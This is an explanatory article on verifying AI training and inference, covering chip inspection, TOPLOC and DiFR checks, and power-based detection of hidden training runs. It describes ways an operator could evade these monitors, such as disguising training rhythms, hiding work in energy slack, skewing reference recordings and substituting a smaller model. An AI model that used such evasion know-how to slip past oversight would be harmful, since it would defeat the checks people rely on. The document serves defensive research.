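*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) studied the symptoms of such corruption in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Some faults produced invalid numbers that spread through the model, or brief jumps in its error rate. Others permanently changed the model's weights. The paper's method repeats the latest training step when it detects a suspicious update. This should work if the fault was temporary, but a chip that makes the same mistake every time could repeat it. Google's Ironwood TPU reduces this problem by repeating operations on different circuits.

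### Shavit's plan for inspecting chips

These checks help an operator who wants the right answer. Governments may also want to check operators they don't trust, for example to enforce a limit on how much computation a company can use to train a model. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out an early plan for doing so:

- Firmware on each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights in its memory.
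- The operator keeps a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights.
- An inspector examines a random sample of chips. For each snapshot, the operator must produce the matching transcript, and the two sides check that retraining from it would lead to those weights.
- Governments track chips through the supply chain, so that nobody can build up a hidden stock.

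The random sample can be fairly small. Suppose an operator uses 1,000 of its 10,000 chips for a forbidden run. If an inspector checks 50 chips, the chance of missing all 1,000 is about 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. This assumes that each of the 1,000 chips saved a snapshot during the run.

The inspector would work with hashes of the snapshots and transcripts, so the operator wouldn't have to hand over its weights or training data. But checking a transcript without seeing it is difficult, and Shavit presented the plan as a set of problems for others to solve. Companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features. The plan also doesn't cover small training runs or stop people from copying and using a forbidden model once it exists.

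*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) notes that trustworthy monitoring depends on attested firmware that nobody has built yet.

### Repeating a language model's answer

An inspector could check inference by running the same model on the same prompt and comparing the answers, but two correct runs can differ because the order of additions affects rounding. Between 256 and 512, the bf16 number format can store only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 256 again, and so does adding another 1. If the chip adds the two 1s first, the total is 258. The order can depend on the type of GPU and on how many other requests it is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model gave 80 different answers to the same prompt in 1,000 runs, even though it was set to always choose the most likely token.

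*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) deals with rounding differences by comparing only numbers that rounding rarely affects. A model represents each token internally as a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Llama 3.1 8B. For every 32 tokens the model generates, the provider stores the 128 largest numbers from the last layer, along with their positions.

To save space, TOPLOC stores a formula that reproduces the value at each position. For example, the line y = 2x + 1 passes through the points (1, 3) and (2, 5), so the coefficients 2 and 1 are enough to recover both values. Similarly, 128 coefficients can represent 128 points. The record takes 258 bytes, compared with 262 KB for the complete lists.

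The verifier then feeds the prompt and the finished answer through its own copy of the model. It can process all the tokens at once, which is much faster than generating them one by one. It compares the 128 stored numbers with its own, and rejects the answer if more than 38 exponents differ or the fractions are too far apart.

| Test | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Same model on different GPUs or software | At most 28 |
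| Secret instruction to praise tacos | At least 67 |
| Secret instruction to advertise a vitamin supplement | At least 95 |
| Different model | At least 125 |

Ong and colleagues therefore report no errors of either kind. But they chose the thresholds using measurements from the same experiments, and they warn that small changes to a prompt or the weights would be harder to detect. Karvonen and colleagues say that TOPLOC's single threshold fails to detect subtler changes such as quantization (storing numbers with fewer bits to save money).

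TOPLOC also can't show which model generated the text. A provider could generate it with a small model, then run the large model over it once to produce a valid record. TOPLOC has still been useful in practice. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) used it while training a model on computers that belonged to many people, and penalized anyone caught cheating. Auditors could check text up to 100 times faster than those computers generated it.

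### Sharing the random numbers

DiFR includes a method, Token-DiFR, that checks the choice of each token. The provider and verifier use the same seed, a number from which both can generate identical random numbers. Each possible token then gets the score:

score = logit + temperature × random number

The logit is the model's rating of the token, and the provider should choose the token with the highest score. Suppose the temperature is 1, the logits for "cat" and "dog" are 2.0 and 1.8, and their random numbers are 0.1 and 0.5. Adding these gives scores of 2.1 and 2.3, so the provider should choose "dog". The verifier's logits might be 2.01 and 1.79 because of rounding, but it would still choose "dog". If the provider claimed "cat", the verifier would record a difference of 2.29 − 2.11 = 0.18.

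More than 98% of tokens match exactly between an honest provider and the verifier. The verifier averages the differences over many tokens because a dishonest provider also produces the right token most of the time. Karvonen and colleagues found that Token-DiFR scored above 0.999 at detecting 4-bit weights after 300 tokens, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Smaller changes, such as storing the attention cache in 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

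A second method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed internal numbers from the model, as TOPLOC does. It can detect 4-bit weights from only two tokens, and at the same accuracy its records are 25% to 75% smaller than those of earlier methods. It doesn't need a shared seed, but it can't check how the provider chose the tokens.

Token-DiFR is better suited to the top-k fault, since dropping the most likely token would often produce a large difference. Karvonen and colleagues tested it on a similar bug. For 1% of tokens, the bug picked at random from the two most likely candidates or, in another version, from the 32 most likely. Token-DiFR detected both versions in Llama 3.1 8B. In a larger model running on a mixture of GPUs, its standard score did not detect the two-token version, but a score that gave more weight to rare large differences did. The verifier would also need a copy of the software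 without the fault. Anthropic's top-k code gave correct results on ordinary processors, so comparing those results with the TPU's could have revealed the problem.

Both methods require the model's weights, so Anthropic could use these methods on its own service, but its customers couldn't. Customers of companies that serve open models can already use Token-DiFR at temperature zero, where no seed is needed. A dishonest company could use the full model only for requests at temperature zero.

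### Telling training from inference

Between October 2023 and January 2025, US developers had to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. To enforce such a rule, an inspector mainly has to know when a chip is training, and may not need to know exactly what it calculated.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. They used these recordings to build a classifier to detect ML training, which was correct 98.2% of the time. It wrongly flagged about 3% of the recordings without training, so a data centre with 10,000 GPUs doing only permitted work could have about 300 false alarms at any moment.

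They then alternated between disguising training and improving the classifier for five rounds. In the last round, they could study the classifier when designing disguises. Because it analysed 5-second periods, one disguise was to train for 4 seconds across the boundary between two periods, so that training filled less than half of each. After learning from other disguises, the classifier detected between 43% and 87% of the hardest ones it hadn't seen.

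Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, object that the operator's software reads these counters and could report false numbers. They instead clamped a current probe around the power cables of an H200 GPU and distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy from 5-second recordings. Training stands out because each step ends with a weight update, during which the GPU mostly waits for memory and its current briefly drops.

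Training was hardest to detect when it was mixed with inference and updated only LoRA's low-rank matrices, which makes the updates very short. The classifier detected this disguise 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. A separate rule that checks for the drop in current raised the detection rate to at least 98%. The four disguises tested slowed training by 28% to 69%.

### Comparing a chip with its declared work

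Both of these classifiers must learn from examples of training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded only the work that an operator had declared, then looked for anything different. The method flagged at least 99.9% of the 5-second periods that contained hidden training, including training disguised in five ways. It also detected all 188 short bursts of training hidden among inference on the test day, typically within 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was active for only half an hour of that time.

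The monitor's weak point is its reference recording. Kimpson set the alarm threshold so that 5% of the recorded periods would exceed it. If the operator secretly trains during 5% of the recording, the threshold rises to the level that training produces. With 18 periods of training added to 340 periods of declared work, the monitor missed the best-hidden training run completely and raised no extra false alarms. The inspector therefore has to supervise the recording, then test the monitor with training that closely resembles the declared work. All the tests used one GPU and one small model.

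One meter for a whole building would be easier to install than thousands of probes. When many chips train together, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that follows this rhythm as it drifts. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false alarm rate, and needed only two readings a second.

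An operator could disguise the rhythm by varying the amount of work in each step. The best version hid training in 73% of five-minute periods, but the detection method still caught 87% of the disguised runs within a day. In a small test, this disguise required 93% more computation to train an equally good model. These detection rates come from simulated power data. Other regular work can produce a similar rhythm. A large battery could hide the rhythm without slowing training, unless the inspector put a meter between the battery and the chips.

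### How much work power can hide

Power is much less useful for measuring how much computation took place, because the energy per operation varies with the numbers, their format and the chip's voltage. Suppose a declared operation might use anything from 1 to 1.5 units of energy. An operator could do it with 1 unit and use the other 0.5 for a hidden operation in a lower-energy format. The meter would show 1.5 units, which is within the expected range, although the chip did twice as many operations as the operator declared.

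Kimpson and colleagues measured these ranges on Nvidia's A100. With every assumption in the cheater's favor, power readings alone couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the chip could do in its declared format. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work can use a faster format. A schedule they constructed could still hide at least 41%.

Recomputation also helps here, because the operator has much less uncertainty to exploit if the inspector can repeat the declared work under the same conditions and measure its energy. With the strictest set of conditions, the limit fell to 5.9%. This calculation assumes that the declared work ran, which a power meter can't confirm. For inference, a check such as Token-DiFR could provide some evidence that it did.

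### Privacy, cost and trust

The methods require different records and expose different information:

| Method | What someone has to record | What the checker could learn | What the checker has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit's plan | Weight snapshots on the chip; transcripts kept by the operator | Facts about each training run, ideally without the weights or data | The chip's firmware and the register of chips |
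| TOPLOC | 258 bytes for every 32 tokens | The prompts and answers it checks | Its own copy of the model |
| Token-DiFR | The tokens and the seed | The prompts and answers it checks | Its own copy of the model and sampling software |
| Built-in counters | Nine readings a second for each GPU | When a GPU is busy and probably whether it is training | The GPU's firmware and the path that delivers the readings |
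| Current probe | Nothing on the chip | The type of work, and possibly details of the model | The probe and the examples or reference recordings |
| Building's power meter | Nothing on the chip | Whether the building's load has a training rhythm | The meter and the expected pattern of permitted work |

TOPLOC and Token-DiFR raise the most direct privacy problem, since the verifier needs the customer's prompt to repeat the work. Inspectors could send their own test prompts instead, but the provider might recognise those prompts and treat them differently. Rahman and Tajdari describe their counters as preserving privacy because the counters don't include weights or training data. That claim is harder to make for a fast current probe, because attackers have used similar measurements to recover a model's layers. Gargiulo and Kulp found that sampling 256 times more slowly hardly affected their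 results, so an agreement could limit the probe's speed. However, Gargiulo and Kulp didn't test how much the slower signal would still reveal about a model.

Most of these methods need little extra computing. Token-DiFR adds no work for the provider, and random checks of a few thousand tokens can detect a persistent problem. Reading the built-in counters doesn't measurably slow a GPU, whereas a more detailed profiling method that Rahman and Tajdari cite makes programs take 13 to 54 times as long to run. Cryptographic proofs would avoid repeating the work, but they are far too slow. According to Ong and colleagues, one system would need about 23 days to prove an answer of 2,000 tokens. Probes need little computing, but inspectors would have to install them and protect them from tampering.

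Trust in the vendor is harder to avoid. Rahman and Tajdari say their method needs counters that the operator can't alter, signed readings and verified monitoring software. On an Nvidia GPU, Nvidia would probably have to provide the first two, and outsiders can't fully inspect its firmware. A government that didn't trust an American company's chips would have little reason to trust their counters. It could use its own probes instead, but only if the operator let its inspectors into the building.
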